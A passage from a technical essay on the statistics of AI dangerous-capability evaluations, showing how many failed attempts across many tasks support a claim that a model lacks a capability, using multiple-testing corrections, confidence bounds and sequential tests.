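In the example, that means one task with a success rate of exactly 1% and 49 that the model can never solve. The 49 always pass, so the chance of a false claim is the chance that the remaining task passes, which is 0.99^299, or 4.95%. More tasks at 1% would make a false claim less likely, just as Berger remarks that a product that misses many standards is easy to catch. If two tasks had rates of 1% and their results were independent, both would pass only 0.25% of the time. With ten such tasks, the chance of a false claim would be less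 than one in a trillion.

The 14,950 attempts are needed to catch a model that can do one dangerous task and nothing else on the list, which is the case where the maximum and the average differ most. Fewer attempts might be enough for a model with several tasks near the threshold, since it would almost never pass the test. But a developer could justify running fewer only with good evidence, from measurements of the spread in success rates, that the rates don't vary that much between tasks.

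Berger cites a theorem from Lehmann's *Testing Multiparameter Hypotheses* (1952). Under somewhat stricter conditions, no other test with the same consumer's risk has a lower producer's risk, among tests where an improvement in the results can never turn a pass into a failure. The example shows why. Suppose a rule allows one success at a task if the other 49 tasks have none. If that task's true rate is 1% and the others' are zero, the rule leads to a false claim whenever the task produces at most one success, which happens 20% of the time.

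Making fewer attempts at some of the tasks fails for a similar reason. With only 200 attempts, a task with a success rate at the threshold would pass the test 13% of the time, and even perfect results on the other 49 tasks would not reveal this.

### Fabrics, generic drugs and apps

Berger's own example is a 1978 industry specification for woven upholstery fabric. It set nine standards, covering breaking strength, tear strength, abrasion, changes in size, flammability, and how well the colour survives water, light, dry rubbing and wet rubbing. He suggests using t-tests on average strength, abrasion and change in size, and binomial tests on the number of pieces that pass for colour and flammability.

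He thinks it would be very difficult to write a realistic statistical model of all nine together, because some are continuous, some are counts, and some are probably correlated. The intersection-union test doesn't need one. An AI developer has much the same problem if some tasks end in a captured flag and others in a score out of a hundred. The developer can combine them in one all-tasks claim as long as each task has its own threshold and its own valid test at the 5% level.

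The best-known use is in medicine, where a generic drug must deliver between 80% and 125% as much of its active ingredient to the blood as the original. In *Roger Berger on Stephen Senn's "Blood Simple" with a response by Senn*, Berger and Senn debate how to interpret the usual test, which Berger and Hsu analysed in 1996 as an intersection-union test. The null hypothesis is that the generic delivers too much or too little. The manufacturer tests each possibility at the 5% level and declares the drugs equivalent only if it can reject both. The overall risk of a wrong declaration is still 5%.

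A drug can't deliver too much and too little at once, but a model could reach the threshold on several of the 50 tasks. Deborah Mayo, the philosopher of statistics who hosted the exchange, asked whether the guarantee still holds in such cases. Her example was a job candidate who must be good at both philosophy and statistics and might be bad at both. She concluded that it does, and Berger's proof covers these cases too, because any one of the failing standards can serve as task j.

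Berger and Hsu also found tests of bioequivalence that are more powerful than the usual one at the same significance level. These tests can declare two drugs equivalent even when the measured difference lies outside the permitted range, which Berger admits is counterintuitive and Senn considers unacceptable in practice. An inability claim based on such a test would be hard to defend to a regulator, because the developer would have to explain why worse results had cleared the model when better ones would not have.

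Berger wrote in 1980 that the method was so simple that it was probably not new, although he had not found it in the literature. His paper appeared in *Technometrics* in 1982. In the exchange with Senn, he points to a 1973 abstract by Gleser that had already stated the result without a proof.

Technology companies face the same choice when they test product changes. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) describes the rules at Spotify. An experiment on a change meant to increase music listening may also have to show that the change does not reduce podcast listening by more than a set margin. Measures like podcast listening are called guardrails, and a change must pass the tests on all of them before release. Schultzberg and colleagues prove that these tests need no correction for how many guardrails there are, although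 the experiment has to be larger to keep good changes from failing one of them by chance.

### A bound on the maximum

Testing the all-tasks claim gives a yes or no answer for one threshold, but the same reasoning can also bound the maximum rate. If we calculate a 95% upper bound for each of the 50 tasks in the ordinary way, the largest of these is a valid 95% upper bound on the maximum rate.

To see why, now let task j be the task with the highest true success rate. Nobody knows which task that is, but it is a fixed fact about the model and doesn't depend on the test results. With 95% confidence, the upper bound for task j is at least its true rate. The largest of the 50 bounds is at least as high as the bound for task j, so it is at least the maximum rate with at least the same confidence. As before, the results on different tasks need not be independent.

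This is most useful when the model sometimes succeeds. Suppose that in 299 attempts at each task, it never succeeds at 48 of the tasks, succeeds once at another, and succeeds three times at the last. The upper bounds on its success rates are then 1.0%, 1.6% and 2.6%, respectively. The developer can't claim that every task is below 1%, but can state with 95% confidence that none is above 2.6%. An attacker with two attempts would then have at most about a 5% chance of succeeding, by the formula for an attacker who can choose any task.

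When every attempt fails, the bound on the maximum comes from the task with the fewest attempts. If 49 tasks had 299 attempts each and one had only 20, perhaps because each run took a day, the bound on the maximum would be 13.9%. More attempts at the other 49 tasks would not lower it.

The result applies only to the maximum. With 50 separate 95% bounds, two or three on average could be lower than the true rates of their tasks, and the largest would still be a valid bound on the maximum. The task with the largest bound also may not be the one with the highest true rate. In the example with three successes on one task, another task with a single success might have a higher true rate.

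### When every attempt fails, the sum is small too

If the model fails every attempt at every task, and the results on different tasks are independent, the developer can say something much stronger. Think of one attempt at each of the 50 tasks as a round. The chance that a round contains no success is

(1 - p_1) × (1 - p_2) × ... × (1 - p_K),

so a whole round behaves like a single attempt at one large task, which counts as solved if the model solves anything in it. After 299 rounds without a success, the 95% upper bound on the chance of any success in a round is 0.997%, exactly the figure for a single task. Since a round is at least as likely to contain a success as any one task in it, this also bounds the maximum.

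It bounds the sum of the success rates as well. Because 1 - p is never more than e^(-p), the probability that all n attempts at every task fail is at most

exp(-n × (p_1 + p_2 + ... + p_K)).

This drops to alpha when the sum reaches ln(1/alpha)/n, or about 3/n at 95% confidence, regardless of the number of tasks. The table gives slightly tighter values, calculated from the pooled bound, for 50 tasks with no successes.

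| Attempts per task | Attempts in all | Bound on the average | Bound on the maximum | Bound on the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 300 | 0.99% | 39.3% | 49.7% |
| 60 | 3,000 | 0.10% | 4.87% | 4.99% |
| 299 | 14,950 | 0.020% | 0.997% | 1.002% |

In the last row, the bounds on the maximum and the sum are almost the same, because 50 tasks with rates just under 1% would almost certainly have produced at least one success in 14,950 attempts.

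The bound on the sum of the success rates matters most when many people are trying many tasks. If attackers make 2,000 attempts at each of the 50 tasks, a maximum rate of 0.997% alone would allow an average of 997 successes in total, while the bound on the sum allows only 20. For a developer worried about total harm, the 14,950 failures therefore support a much stronger claim than that every task is below the threshold.

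Engineers know this problem as estimating the reliability of a series system, a machine that fails if any one of its parts fails, from separate tests of the parts. Each task corresponds to a part, and a success by the model corresponds to a failure of that part. *Bounds for Optimal Confidence Limits for Series Systems* (Harris and Soms, 1980) gives a theoretical justification for a method that converts the results for all the parts into an equivalent number of failures for the least-tested part. When no part has failed, that number is zero and the method is exact, so the bound depends only on how many tests the least-tested part received.

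The advantage shrinks quickly once the model has any successes. Suppose it succeeds once in 299 attempts at each of ten tasks and never at the other 40. The largest single-task bound is 1.6%, the same as if only one task had produced a success. The method in Harris and Soms treats the ten successes as equivalent to 9.85 successes in 299 rounds, which raises the bound on the chance of at least one success in a round to about 5.5%.

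### Claims that do need a correction

The warning about multiple comparisons comes from a different kind of claim. Suppose an evaluator will declare a model dangerous if any of the 50 tasks has a success rate above 1%. The null hypothesis is then that none of them does, and a single positive test is enough to reject it. Statisticians call this a union-intersection test, and Rubin (2026), in *p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach*, traces it to work by Roy in 1953.

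For a single task, seven successes in 299 attempts would be convincing evidence of a success rate above 1%, since a task with a rate of exactly 1% produces at least that many only 3.2% of the time. But if all 50 tasks had rates of exactly 1% and independent results, at least one would reach seven successes 81% of the time. To keep the chance of any false positive below 5%, the evaluator has to test each task at about a fiftieth of the usual significance level, which requires at least ten successes.

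| | Showing that every task is below the threshold | Showing that some task is above it |
|---|---|---|
| Null hypothesis | At least one task reaches the threshold | No task exceeds the threshold |
| Results that permit the claim | All 50 tests reject | Any one test rejects |
| What another test does to the chance of a wrong claim | Lowers it or leaves it unchanged | Raises it or leaves it unchanged |
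| Level for each of 50 tests | 5% | About 0.1% |

Schultzberg and colleagues point out that the common corrections assume the rule in the right-hand column and are typically wrong for a decision that follows another rule. A developer who applied such a correction to the all-tasks claim would run more than twice as many attempts to guard against an error that the 5% tests already control.

The all-tasks claim does need protection against repeated attempts. Suppose the model has a 1% success rate on one task, and the developer discards the results and starts again whenever the model succeeds. The chance of getting a set of results with no successes is 9.7% if the developer makes up to two attempts, and 22% with up to five. Rubin argues that unreported tests like these leave the error rate of the reported claim unchanged, because he thinks that rate depends only on the inference a researcher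 states. He opposes the view, which he associates with Mayo, that it depends on everything the researcher did. Mayo's view is more useful for a safety claim, because the public needs to know how often the developer's whole procedure would clear a dangerous model. The developer should therefore fix the number of attempts in advance and count every success.

Dropping tasks causes the same problem. If two of the 50 tasks fail their tests and the developer claims that the other 48 are below the threshold, the developer has used the results to choose which tasks the claim covers. Berger's proof no longer applies, because a task at the threshold can now be included in the claim by passing its own test, even if others fail. A claim that covers only the tasks that pass needs a stricter test for each task.

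## Clearing individual tasks: simultaneous bounds and multiple-comparison corrections

A list of only the tasks that passed their tests is a task-by-task claim. A developer whose model solved two of the 50 tasks might make such a claim about the other 48 to concentrate safeguards on those two.

To see why 299 failures per task are not enough to support the list, imagine a model whose true success rate is 1% on all 50 tasks, so that none of them belongs on it. In 299 attempts, any particular task has a 4.95% chance of producing no successes. If the results on different tasks are independent, the chance that at least one task produces none is

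1 - (1 - 0.0495)^50 ≈ 92%.

The developer would very probably clear at least one task wrongly, and would wrongly clear two or three on average. The same model would pass the test for the all-tasks claim less than once in 10^65 tries, because it would have to fail every attempt at all 50 tasks.

Drug regulators make the same distinction. Under the US Food and Drug Administration's guidance *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022), a company needs no correction if its drug must succeed on every measure. For example, a migraine treatment may have to relieve both the pain and the patient's most bothersome other symptom. The company does need a correction if success on any one measure is enough, as with a burn treatment that might either speed healing or reduce scarring.

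The error to control is a false clearance anywhere on the list, and statisticians call the chance of at least one such error the familywise error rate. It matters because the developer relies on the whole list when deciding where to relax safeguards, and an attacker can look for the entry that is wrong. Treating the list as 48 separate claims, each with its own 5% chance of error and no correction for the others, would be reasonable if each reader relied on a single entry, such as a power company that cares only about attacks on its own control software.

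### Dividing the error among the tasks

Bonferroni's correction divides alpha by the number of tasks. Each of the 50 tasks gets an error probability of 0.05/50, or 0.1%, and the number of straight failures it needs is

n = ln(alpha/K) / ln(1 - p0) ≈ ln(K/alpha) / p0.

The exact formula gives 687.3, so the developer needs 688 failures per task, or 34,400 in all. The proof relies only on the fact that the chance of at least one of several events is no more than the sum of their chances, so the results on different tasks don't have to be independent. At most 50 tasks are within reach, and the developer clears each of those with a probability of at most 0.1%, so the chance of any false clearance is at most 5%.

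Hemerik (2026), in *Multiple Testing*, shows that the same argument gives a tighter limit: alpha multiplied by the share of tasks that are within reach. If 5 of 50 tasks are within reach, the chance of a false clearance is at most 0.5%, and the developer is testing more than the 5% standard requires. But the developer could use the tighter limit to test less only if they knew how many tasks are within reach, which is what they are trying to find out.

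Dividing alpha by the number of tasks, K, also produces simultaneous bounds, which are upper bounds that hold for all 50 tasks at once with 95% confidence. After n failures and no successes, the bound for a task is 1 - (alpha/K)^(1/n), which is 2.3% after 299 failures, compared with 1.0% for a task tested alone. With 688 attempts at each task, the bound is 1.0% for a task with no successes and 1.3% for a task with one. The developer can therefore publish an upper bound for every task, including those that did not pass. *Nobody Puts Bonferroni in a Corner* (2026) defends the correction partly because some more powerful methods do not provide such intervals for every quantity.

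The shares of alpha need not be equal, as long as the developer fixes them before testing. If ten of the tasks were expensive to run, the developer could split half of alpha evenly among those ten and the other half evenly among the remaining 40. Each of the ten would then need 597 failures, and each of the other 40 would need 735.

Šidák's correction replaces the sum of the chances with a product, which is exact if the results on different tasks are independent. Each task then gets an error probability of 1 - (1 - alpha)^(1/K), or 0.1025%, and needs 685 failures. At a threshold of 1%, this saves at most about three attempts per task, however many tasks there are, which is too few to justify the extra assumption. Hemerik warns that the overall error probability can exceed alpha when results are negatively related, meaning that a success at one task tends to go with failures at another.

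### Clearing tasks in steps

Stepwise methods use the results on some tasks to relax the standard for others. They work with p-values, where a task's p-value is the probability that the model would succeed as few times as it did, or fewer, if its success rate on that task were exactly 1%.

Holm's method has three steps:

1. Order the tasks from the smallest p-value to the largest.
2. Compare the smallest with alpha/50. If it is no larger, clear that task and compare the next with alpha/49, then alpha/48, and so on.
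3. Stop at the first p-value that is too large, and clear neither that task nor any after it.

Like Bonferroni's correction, this method keeps the chance of any false clearance to at most 5%, however the results on different tasks depend on each other. It always clears at least as many tasks as Bonferroni's, and sometimes more. For example, suppose the developer makes 688 attempts at each task, and the model never succeeds at 45 tasks, succeeds once at three and twice at two. The table includes a third method, Hochberg's, which requires a further assumption.

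| Successes in 688 attempts | Tasks | p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 0.099% | Cleared | Cleared | Cleared |
| 1 | 3 | 0.79% | Not cleared | Cleared | Cleared |
| 2 | 2 | 3.2% | Not cleared | Not cleared | Cleared |

Only the 45 tasks without a success pass Bonferroni's p-value limit of 0.1%. Under Holm's method, clearing those 45 leaves five tasks, which raises the limit to 0.05/5, or 1%, and the three tasks with one success also pass. The last two would need a p-value of 2.5% or less.

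Holm's method still requires 688 failures per task if every task has the same number of attempts and no successes, because the first task has to pass at alpha/50. It can help when the numbers of attempts differ. If the developer had 1,000 failures on each of 40 cheap tasks, 528 on each of the ten expensive ones would be enough to clear all 50.

Closed testing, a general recipe for building such methods, explains why Holm's is valid. For every group of tasks, the developer tests the hypothesis that all the tasks in the group are within reach. They clear a task only if they reject this hypothesis at the 5% level for every group containing it. Suppose that tasks 3, 17 and 40 are the only ones within reach. To clear any of them, the developer would have to reject the hypothesis for the group of exactly those three. That hypothesis is true, so the developer rejects it at most 5% of the time. They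 don't need to know which tasks are within reach, because the procedure tests every group.

Fifty tasks form about 10^15 groups, too many to test one by one. But Hemerik proves that Holm's procedure clears exactly the same tasks as testing every group with Bonferroni's rule, and it takes at most 50 steps.

### Starting from the largest p-value

Hochberg's method uses the same limits as Holm's but starts with the largest p-value. If it is no more than alpha, the developer clears every task. Otherwise, they set that task aside and compare the next largest p-value with alpha/2, the one after that with alpha/3, and so on until one is within its limit. They then clear that task and every task with a smaller p-value. In the example, the largest p-value is 3.2%, so they clear all 50 tasks.

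The first comparison is the same as the test for the all-tasks claim. The method therefore lets the developer make that claim if every task passes, or claim a shorter list of tasks if some do not. The correction grows with the number of tasks set aside. Suppose the model succeeds at some tasks often enough that their p-values exceed 5%, and never succeeds at the rest.

| Tasks set aside | Failures needed at each remaining task |
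|---|---|
| 0 | 299 |
| 1 | 368 |
| 2 | 408 |
| 4 | 459 |
| 9 | 528 |
| 24 | 619 |
| 49 | 688 |

A developer whose model solved two tasks could therefore clear the other 48 with 408 failures each, instead of 688. The developer has to choose the number of attempts before knowing how many tasks the model will solve, but 459 attempts per task would be enough to clear the rest if the model solved no more than four.

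Huang and Hsu, in *Hochberg's step-up method*, require the test results to be independent or to satisfy a strong form of positive dependence for the method to be valid. According to the FDA, simulations suggest that the method usually controls the error when results are positively correlated, but it fails for some negatively correlated ones. Separate runs with nothing in common are independent, so they meet Huang and Hsu's condition. A developer could violate it by using one randomly chosen prompt on all 50 tasks in each round, if prompts that help with some tasks hinder others.

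The FDA also describes a fixed-sequence method, which needs neither a correction nor an assumption about dependence. The developer orders the tasks before testing, tests each at the full 5% level and stops at the first that does not pass. The developer can falsely clear a task only if the first task in the order that is truly within the model's reach passes its test, which has a probability of at most 5%. With this method, the developer needs only 299 failures per task. They might start with the tasks that earlier versions of the model found hardest. But one success on an early task prevents them from clearing any later task, however badly the model does on it.

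### Near-duplicate tasks

A test suite may contain several versions of nearly the same task, and Bonferroni's correction counts each version separately. Whether this makes the correction too strict depends on how the developer runs the attempts. Suppose the 50 tasks fall into five groups of ten, and the developer scores each run against all ten tasks in a group, with the same result for all ten every time. This leaves five separate chances of error. With 688 failures per task, the chance of a false clearance is at most 0.5%, and 459 failures per task would have been enough to keep it below 5%.

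If the developer runs every task separately, a chance streak of failures at one task does not make a streak at its near-duplicate any more likely, even if their success rates are identical. With all 50 success rates at 1% and 688 attempts each, the chance of a false clearance is 4.8%, so Bonferroni's correction is barely conservative. The correction does ignore that ten near-identical tasks probably have similar success rates, but using that information requires a statistical model of how the rates are related.

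Partial dependence between tests can make little difference. *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2026) considers ten tests at the 5% level. If the tests were independent, at least one would wrongly reject about 40% of the time. They are positively correlated because they share samples, but this lowers the figure only a little. In Huang and Hsu's example of three normally distributed test statistics with correlations of 0.5, allowing for the correlation lowers the strictest critical value from 2.13 to 2.06 standard deviations.

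For strongly dependent results, Hemerik suggests resampling methods, which estimate the dependence from the data. But an inability test would provide little information about dependence. If the model never succeeds at either of two tasks, the results do not show whether its successes would have coincided.

### Controlling the share of wrong clearances

The developer could clear more tasks if it accepted a few wrong clearances. The Benjamini-Hochberg method controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of cleared tasks that are within reach. The developer orders the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last position i at which the p-value is no more than i × alpha/K, and clears the first i tasks. If the results are independent, the false discovery rate is at most 5%.

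That guarantee is too weak for a safety claim, because an attacker needs only one wrongly cleared task. Suppose the model can never solve 25 of the tasks and has a 1% success rate on each of the other 25, and the developer runs 368 attempts per task and clears the tasks with no successes. On average, 2.3% of the cleared tasks would be ones the model can sometimes solve, which is well under the limit. But the list of cleared tasks would contain at least one such task 47% of the time.

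Huang and Hsu reject the false discovery rate for clinical trials in which a drug must work on every measure, and their reason also applies here. If the model never solves 49 of 50 tasks and always solves the last one, a rule that clears all 50 without looking at the results would be wrong about 2% of its list, which a 5% limit on the false discovery rate allows. The Benjamini-Hochberg method would not clear a task that the model always solves, but the limit it meets would allow another method to do so.

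The developer could also loosen the test by padding the suite with tasks that no model can solve. In the example with 25 tasks of each kind, adding 50 such tasks would reduce the number of failures needed on each task from 368 to 327. Under Bonferroni's correction, by contrast, adding tasks makes the test stricter.

*Multiple Testing for Exploratory Research* (Goeman and Solari, 2011) also points out that choosing a subset of the results after a false discovery rate procedure can push the error rate above its limit. If a developer quoted only the bioweapons tasks from the list, the 5% figure might no longer hold for them. A familywise guarantee still holds for any part of the list, because a list without errors has no errors in any of its parts.

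Goeman and Solari instead use closed testing to bound the number of wrong entries in any set of results, even a set the researcher picks after seeing the data. A developer could use this bound to decide which tasks to test further. But a safety claim about a freely chosen task would require the bound to be zero.

### The largest success rate among unsolved tasks

Colombi, Beraha and colleagues (2026) study a closely related problem in *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design*. One of their applications is cancer genetics, where they ask how common a mutation could be if it has not appeared in any of n patients' tumours. In an AI evaluation, the tasks correspond to mutations and the attempts to patients, so the question becomes how high the model's success rate could be on any task it has never solved.

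Their starting point is Bonferroni's correction applied to the rule of three, which gives an upper bound of

ln(K/alpha) / n.

K includes every task tested, even those that the model solved. With 50 tasks and 400 attempts at each, the bound is 1.73%.

Colombi and colleagues warn that correcting for only the unsolved tasks makes the bound fail more often than it should. Suppose the true success rate is 1% on all 50 tasks. After 400 attempts at each, there is a 53% chance that one or two tasks remain unsolved. Counting only those would give a bound of 0.75% for one task or 0.92% for two. Both are below the true rate, so a bound that should be wrong at most 5% of the time would be wrong at least 53% of the time. The remaining tasks are unsolved only because of bad luck, which could have occurred on any of the 50 tasks. Hochberg's method avoids this mistake because it becomes stricter as the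 model solves more tasks.

Colombi and colleagues do find a valid way to use the results. They replace K with an effective number of tasks,

m = (1 - s_1/n)^b + ... + (1 - s_K/n)^b,

where s_i is the number of successes at task i and b is a number such as ln(n). An unsolved task adds 1 to this sum, while a task that the model solves half the time adds almost nothing. Apart from a very small remainder, the bound becomes

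ln((m + e)/alpha) / (n - b),

where e allows for the error in estimating m from the data. This version assumes that the results on different tasks are independent, and its confidence is very slightly below 95%.

For an inability claim, the improvement is modest at best. With 688 attempts at each of 50 tasks, if the model solves 40 tasks half the time and never solves the other ten, m is about 10 and e about 5, and the bound on the ten unsolved tasks falls from 1.00% to 0.84%. If the model never solves any of the 50, the bound is 1.03%, slightly worse than the simple bound. The two bounds were also nearly indistinguishable in simulations by Colombi and colleagues when many categories remained unseen or extremely rare.

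They also prove that the logarithm cannot be removed in general. A bound that is valid whatever the true rates are must sometimes be at least of the order of ln(u/alpha)/n, where u is the number of unsolved tasks. Their proof uses a set of tasks that all have the same success rate. Whenever at least one of these remains unsolved, the bound is correct only if it is at least as high as that rate, and it may be wrong at most 5% of the time. With 50 tasks at 1%, the chance that at least one remains unsolved falls to 5% only after the developer has made 685 attempts at each, which is Šidák's figure.

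The all-tasks claim still requires only 299 failures per task. A bound on the unsolved tasks requires more failures per task because it must also hold when the model has solved 49 tasks and failed every attempt at the remaining one by chance.

### Several capabilities at once

In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (listed for ICML 2026), Bukkapatnam and Karuturi treat a negative capability claim as a one-sided hypothesis test against a safety threshold. They apply their methods to published data and find that several widely cited evaluations with negative results were statistically underpowered at the thresholds that the accompanying policy claims implied. Those evaluations had too little chance of supporting such a claim even if the capability was absent.

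They also propose a sequential test, in which the evaluator checks the results as they come in and stops once they are conclusive. It needs up to 40% fewer attempts on average when the capability is absent. At a threshold of 1%, the minimum is 299 straight failures, so the saving must be relative to longer fixed tests that allow an occasional success. For example, a fixed test that allows two successes takes 628 attempts. A sequential test designed to distinguish a 1% success rate from 0.1% can stop after 332 straight failures, and each success adds about 255 attempts.

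Stopping early is legitimate here because the evaluator sets the stopping rule in advance and accounts for it when calculating the error. Colombi and colleagues also suggest sampling until their bound falls below the threshold. A bound that is valid for each fixed number of attempts isn't necessarily valid when the results determine that number, although their stopping rule controlled the risk in their simulations. Bonferroni's correction is easy to combine with sequential tests, since each task can have its own test at the 0.1% level. In the example, this raises the number of straight failures the sequential test requires from 332 to 764.

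Bukkapatnam and Karuturi derive Bonferroni and Simes corrections for testing several capabilities at once. Whether a correction is appropriate depends on what the evaluator wants to show. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends lenient corrections in studies of whether AI makes people more capable of causing harm, because the Bonferroni correction can hide real risks. These studies look for evidence of danger, so a stricter test makes danger harder to find, whereas in an inability test it makes the model harder to declare safe.

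Simes's test rejects the overall hypothesis if, for at least one i, the i-th smallest of the K p-values is no more than i × alpha/K. For inability claims, the overall hypothesis is that the model has every capability, so rejecting it shows only that the model lacks at least one. The test would reject this hypothesis for a model that always solved 49 of 50 tasks and failed 688 times in a row on the last. To identify which capabilities are absent, the evaluator has to use Simes's test inside closed testing, as Hommel's method does. This procedure's validity requires an assumption about the dependence between results, which Hemerik considers very mild.

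Simes's test on its own suits an attack that needs every step, because a model that can't do one step can't complete the attack. If the developer names the step before testing, 299 failures at that step are enough. If the developer instead tests all ten steps of an attack and relies on whichever one the model fails, they need 528 failures at that step, or 459 at each of two.

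## How the number of attempts grows with the number of tasks

The number of attempts a developer needs depends on the number of tasks and on what the developer wants to claim about them. The table gives the totals for a threshold of 1% and 95% confidence, if the model fails every attempt.

| Tasks | Average rate is below 1% | Every task is below 1% | Each task on a list is below 1% (Bonferroni) |
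|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 299 | 299 | 299 |
| 10 | 299 | 2,990 | 5,280 |
| 50 | 299 | 14,950 | 34,400 |
| 100 | 299 | 29,900 | 75,700 |
| 1,000 | 299 | 299,000 | 986,000 |

With 1,000 tasks and 299 attempts, at least 701 tasks get no attempt. The claim about the average still holds if the developer picks a task at random for each attempt, because each attempt's probability of success then equals the average rate.

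### Where the growth comes from

All three totals start from the number of straight failures needed for a single task, which is about ln(1/alpha)/p0. A claim about the average needs that many in total, whatever K is. The all-tasks claim needs that many at each task, or

K × ln(1/alpha) / p0,

which grows in proportion to K. For a task-by-task claim, Bonferroni's correction replaces alpha with alpha/K, and the total becomes

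K × ln(K/alpha) / p0 = K × ln(1/alpha) / p0 + K × ln(K) / p0.

The last term comes from the correction, and it makes the total number of attempts grow like K log K. The logarithm rises slowly. At 95% confidence, the correction doubles the number of attempts needed for the all-tasks claim at 20 tasks, triples it at 400 and quadruples it at 8,000. Going from 50 tasks to 1,000 raises the number of attempts per task by only 43%, from 688 to 986, so most of the increase in the total comes from having twenty times as many tasks.

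For the all-tasks claim, lowering the threshold from 1% to 0.1% costs as much as testing ten times as many tasks at 1%. At $3.81 a run, the price Irregular gave for its cryptographic challenge, supporting the claim at 1% costs about $57,000 for 50 tasks and $1.1 million for 1,000.

### Dividing a fixed budget

A developer may instead have a fixed budget of N attempts and want to know what it can support. Spread evenly, the budget gives each task N/K attempts. If they all fail, the rule of three puts the bound on the maximum rate at about

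3 / (N/K) = 3K/N.

The table gives exact bounds for 15,000 attempts.

| Tasks | Attempts per task | Bound on the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,500 | 0.20% |
| 50 | 300 | 0.99% |
| 500 | 30 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 15 | 18.1% |

Splitting the attempts evenly across tasks gives the lowest bound on the highest success rate, because the task with the fewest attempts determines that bound. Testing fewer tasks also lowers the bound, but the bound then covers only those tasks.

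Splitting the attempts evenly is wrong if the tasks have different thresholds. Suppose that 5 of the 50 tasks would lead to much worse harm, so the developer sets their threshold at 0.1% and keeps 1% for the rest. Each task needs about ln(1/alpha) divided by its own threshold, which gives 2,995 attempts at each severe task and 299 at each of the others. The total is 28,430 attempts, and the five severe tasks account for more than half of them. The all-tasks claim still needs no correction, since Berger's proof allows a separate threshold for each task.

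If the developer can make only 14,950 attempts, the best division keeps the same proportions, with about 1,574 attempts at each severe task and 157 at each of the others. The bounds are then 0.19% and 1.9%, each about 1.9 times its threshold. An even split would bring the bounds for the other 45 tasks below their threshold but leave the bounds for the severe tasks at ten times theirs.

With the full 28,430 failures, and independent results on different tasks, the developer can say more. The chance of seeing no successes is at most

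exp(-3 × (p_1/p0_1 + ... + p_K/p0_K)),

where p0_i is the threshold for task i. At 95% confidence, the ratios of the success rates to their thresholds therefore add up to no more than about 1. If one severe task were at half its threshold, the ratios for the other 49 tasks could add up to only another half.

### When one attempt can count for several tasks

These totals assume that an attempt at one task gives no information about another. Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026), in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, work out when an evaluator can use fewer attempts. They consider a set of m environments, each a probability distribution over test items, such as the mix of questions that one group of users asks. The evaluator wants to estimate the model's average loss in each environment to within a margin epsilon. For an inability claim, the average loss would be the model's success rate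 on dangerous items.

If the environments are unrelated, any method needs on the order of m/epsilon^2 samples. The proof gives each environment a single item of its own and randomly sets the model's loss rate on it to 2 × epsilon above or below one half. An estimate within epsilon of the true rate would show which side of one half it is on. Determining the side is like determining which way a slightly biased coin leans, which takes on the order of 1/epsilon^2 tosses. Samples from one environment don't help with any other, so the evaluator needs that many samples for each of the m environments.

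Wu and colleagues add that estimating only the worst-case loss is no easier. The evaluator doesn't know which environment is worst, and any of them could have a slightly higher rate. Testing each environment separately with a Bonferroni correction takes on the order of m log(m)/epsilon^2 samples, the same K log K growth as in the table.

Because of the 1/epsilon^2 factor, this seems to require many more attempts than an inability test. Estimating a rate near 50% to within one percentage point takes about 9,600 attempts at 95% confidence, or 480,000 for 50 environments. Showing that a rate is below 1% takes only 299 attempts, all of them failures, because results vary much less when the rate is close to zero. In both cases, the number of attempts grows in proportion to the number of unrelated tasks.

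The cost falls if the environments share items. The evaluator can then draw all the items from one common distribution, q, and reuse each result for every environment. In environment i, a result on item z gets the weight p_i(z)/q(z), which is how much more often the item occurs there than in q. (Here p_i(z) is the probability of the item, not a success rate.) Very uneven weights make the estimates noisy. The chi-squared divergence measures this unevenness as the average, over items drawn from q, of

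(p_i(z)/q(z) - 1)^2.

The evaluator chooses q to make the largest divergence among the m environments as small as possible, and the resulting value is the chi-squared radius, V. Wu and colleagues' method needs on the order of (1 + V) × log(m/alpha)/epsilon^2 samples, where alpha is the chance that any of the m estimates is off by more than epsilon.

If 50 environments have no items in common, V is 49 and the method saves nothing. If each environment is a different half of the same pool of items, the weights are all 0 or 2 and V is at most 1, so the factor 1 + V is at most 2 instead of 50. Wu and colleagues prove that methods that sample from a common distribution cannot avoid the dependence on V, provided no environment gives very rare items far more weight than that distribution does. The log(m) is also unavoidable in general for estimating every environment's loss, even when V is small.

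The success rate in any half of the pool is at most twice the rate in the whole pool. If the model fails all 598 attempts on items drawn at random from the pool, the upper bound on its success rate is 0.5% for the whole pool and therefore 1% for every half, however many halves the developer considers.

These rates are averages, however, so the model might still solve one particular item every time. Overlap therefore helps when attackers cannot choose what they face, such as the software a target runs, but not when they can pick from 50 separate tasks.

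### Ruling in and ruling out

We have assumed so far that the developer sets the number of attempts at each task before starting. In adaptive testing, the developer instead uses the results as they come in to choose which task to try next and when to stop. This can save many attempts if the model has a dangerous capability, but almost none if it doesn't.

The theory comes from research on multi-armed bandits, problems in which a player repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average payoffs. Kaufmann, Koolen and Garivier (2018), in *Sequential Test for the Lowest Mean*, ask how many samples it takes to decide whether the lowest of several averages is below a threshold. Swapping success and failure makes this the problem of deciding whether the highest success rate is above a threshold.

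Their answer depends on how much evidence each attempt provides. For a task with success rate p, the average evidence per attempt against a rate of p0 is

d(p, p0) = p × ln(p/p0) + (1 - p) × ln((1 - p)/(1 - p0)),

known as the Kullback-Leibler divergence. For a small alpha, the lowest average number of attempts that a reliable method can achieve is about

- ln(1/alpha) / d(p_max, p0) to rule in, meaning to show that some task is above the threshold when one is;
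- ln(1/alpha) × (1/d(p_1, p0) + ... + 1/d(p_K, p0)) to rule out, meaning to show that every task is below it when they all are.

Ruling in requires evidence about only the most solvable task, while ruling out requires evidence about all of them.

Suppose the model has a 10% success rate on one of the 50 tasks. A success is ten times as likely at a rate of 10% as at 1%, so each success adds ln(10), or 2.30, to the evidence. Each failure subtracts 0.095. The evidence grows by an average of 0.144 per attempt, so it takes about 21 attempts to reach the required ln(20), or about 3.0.

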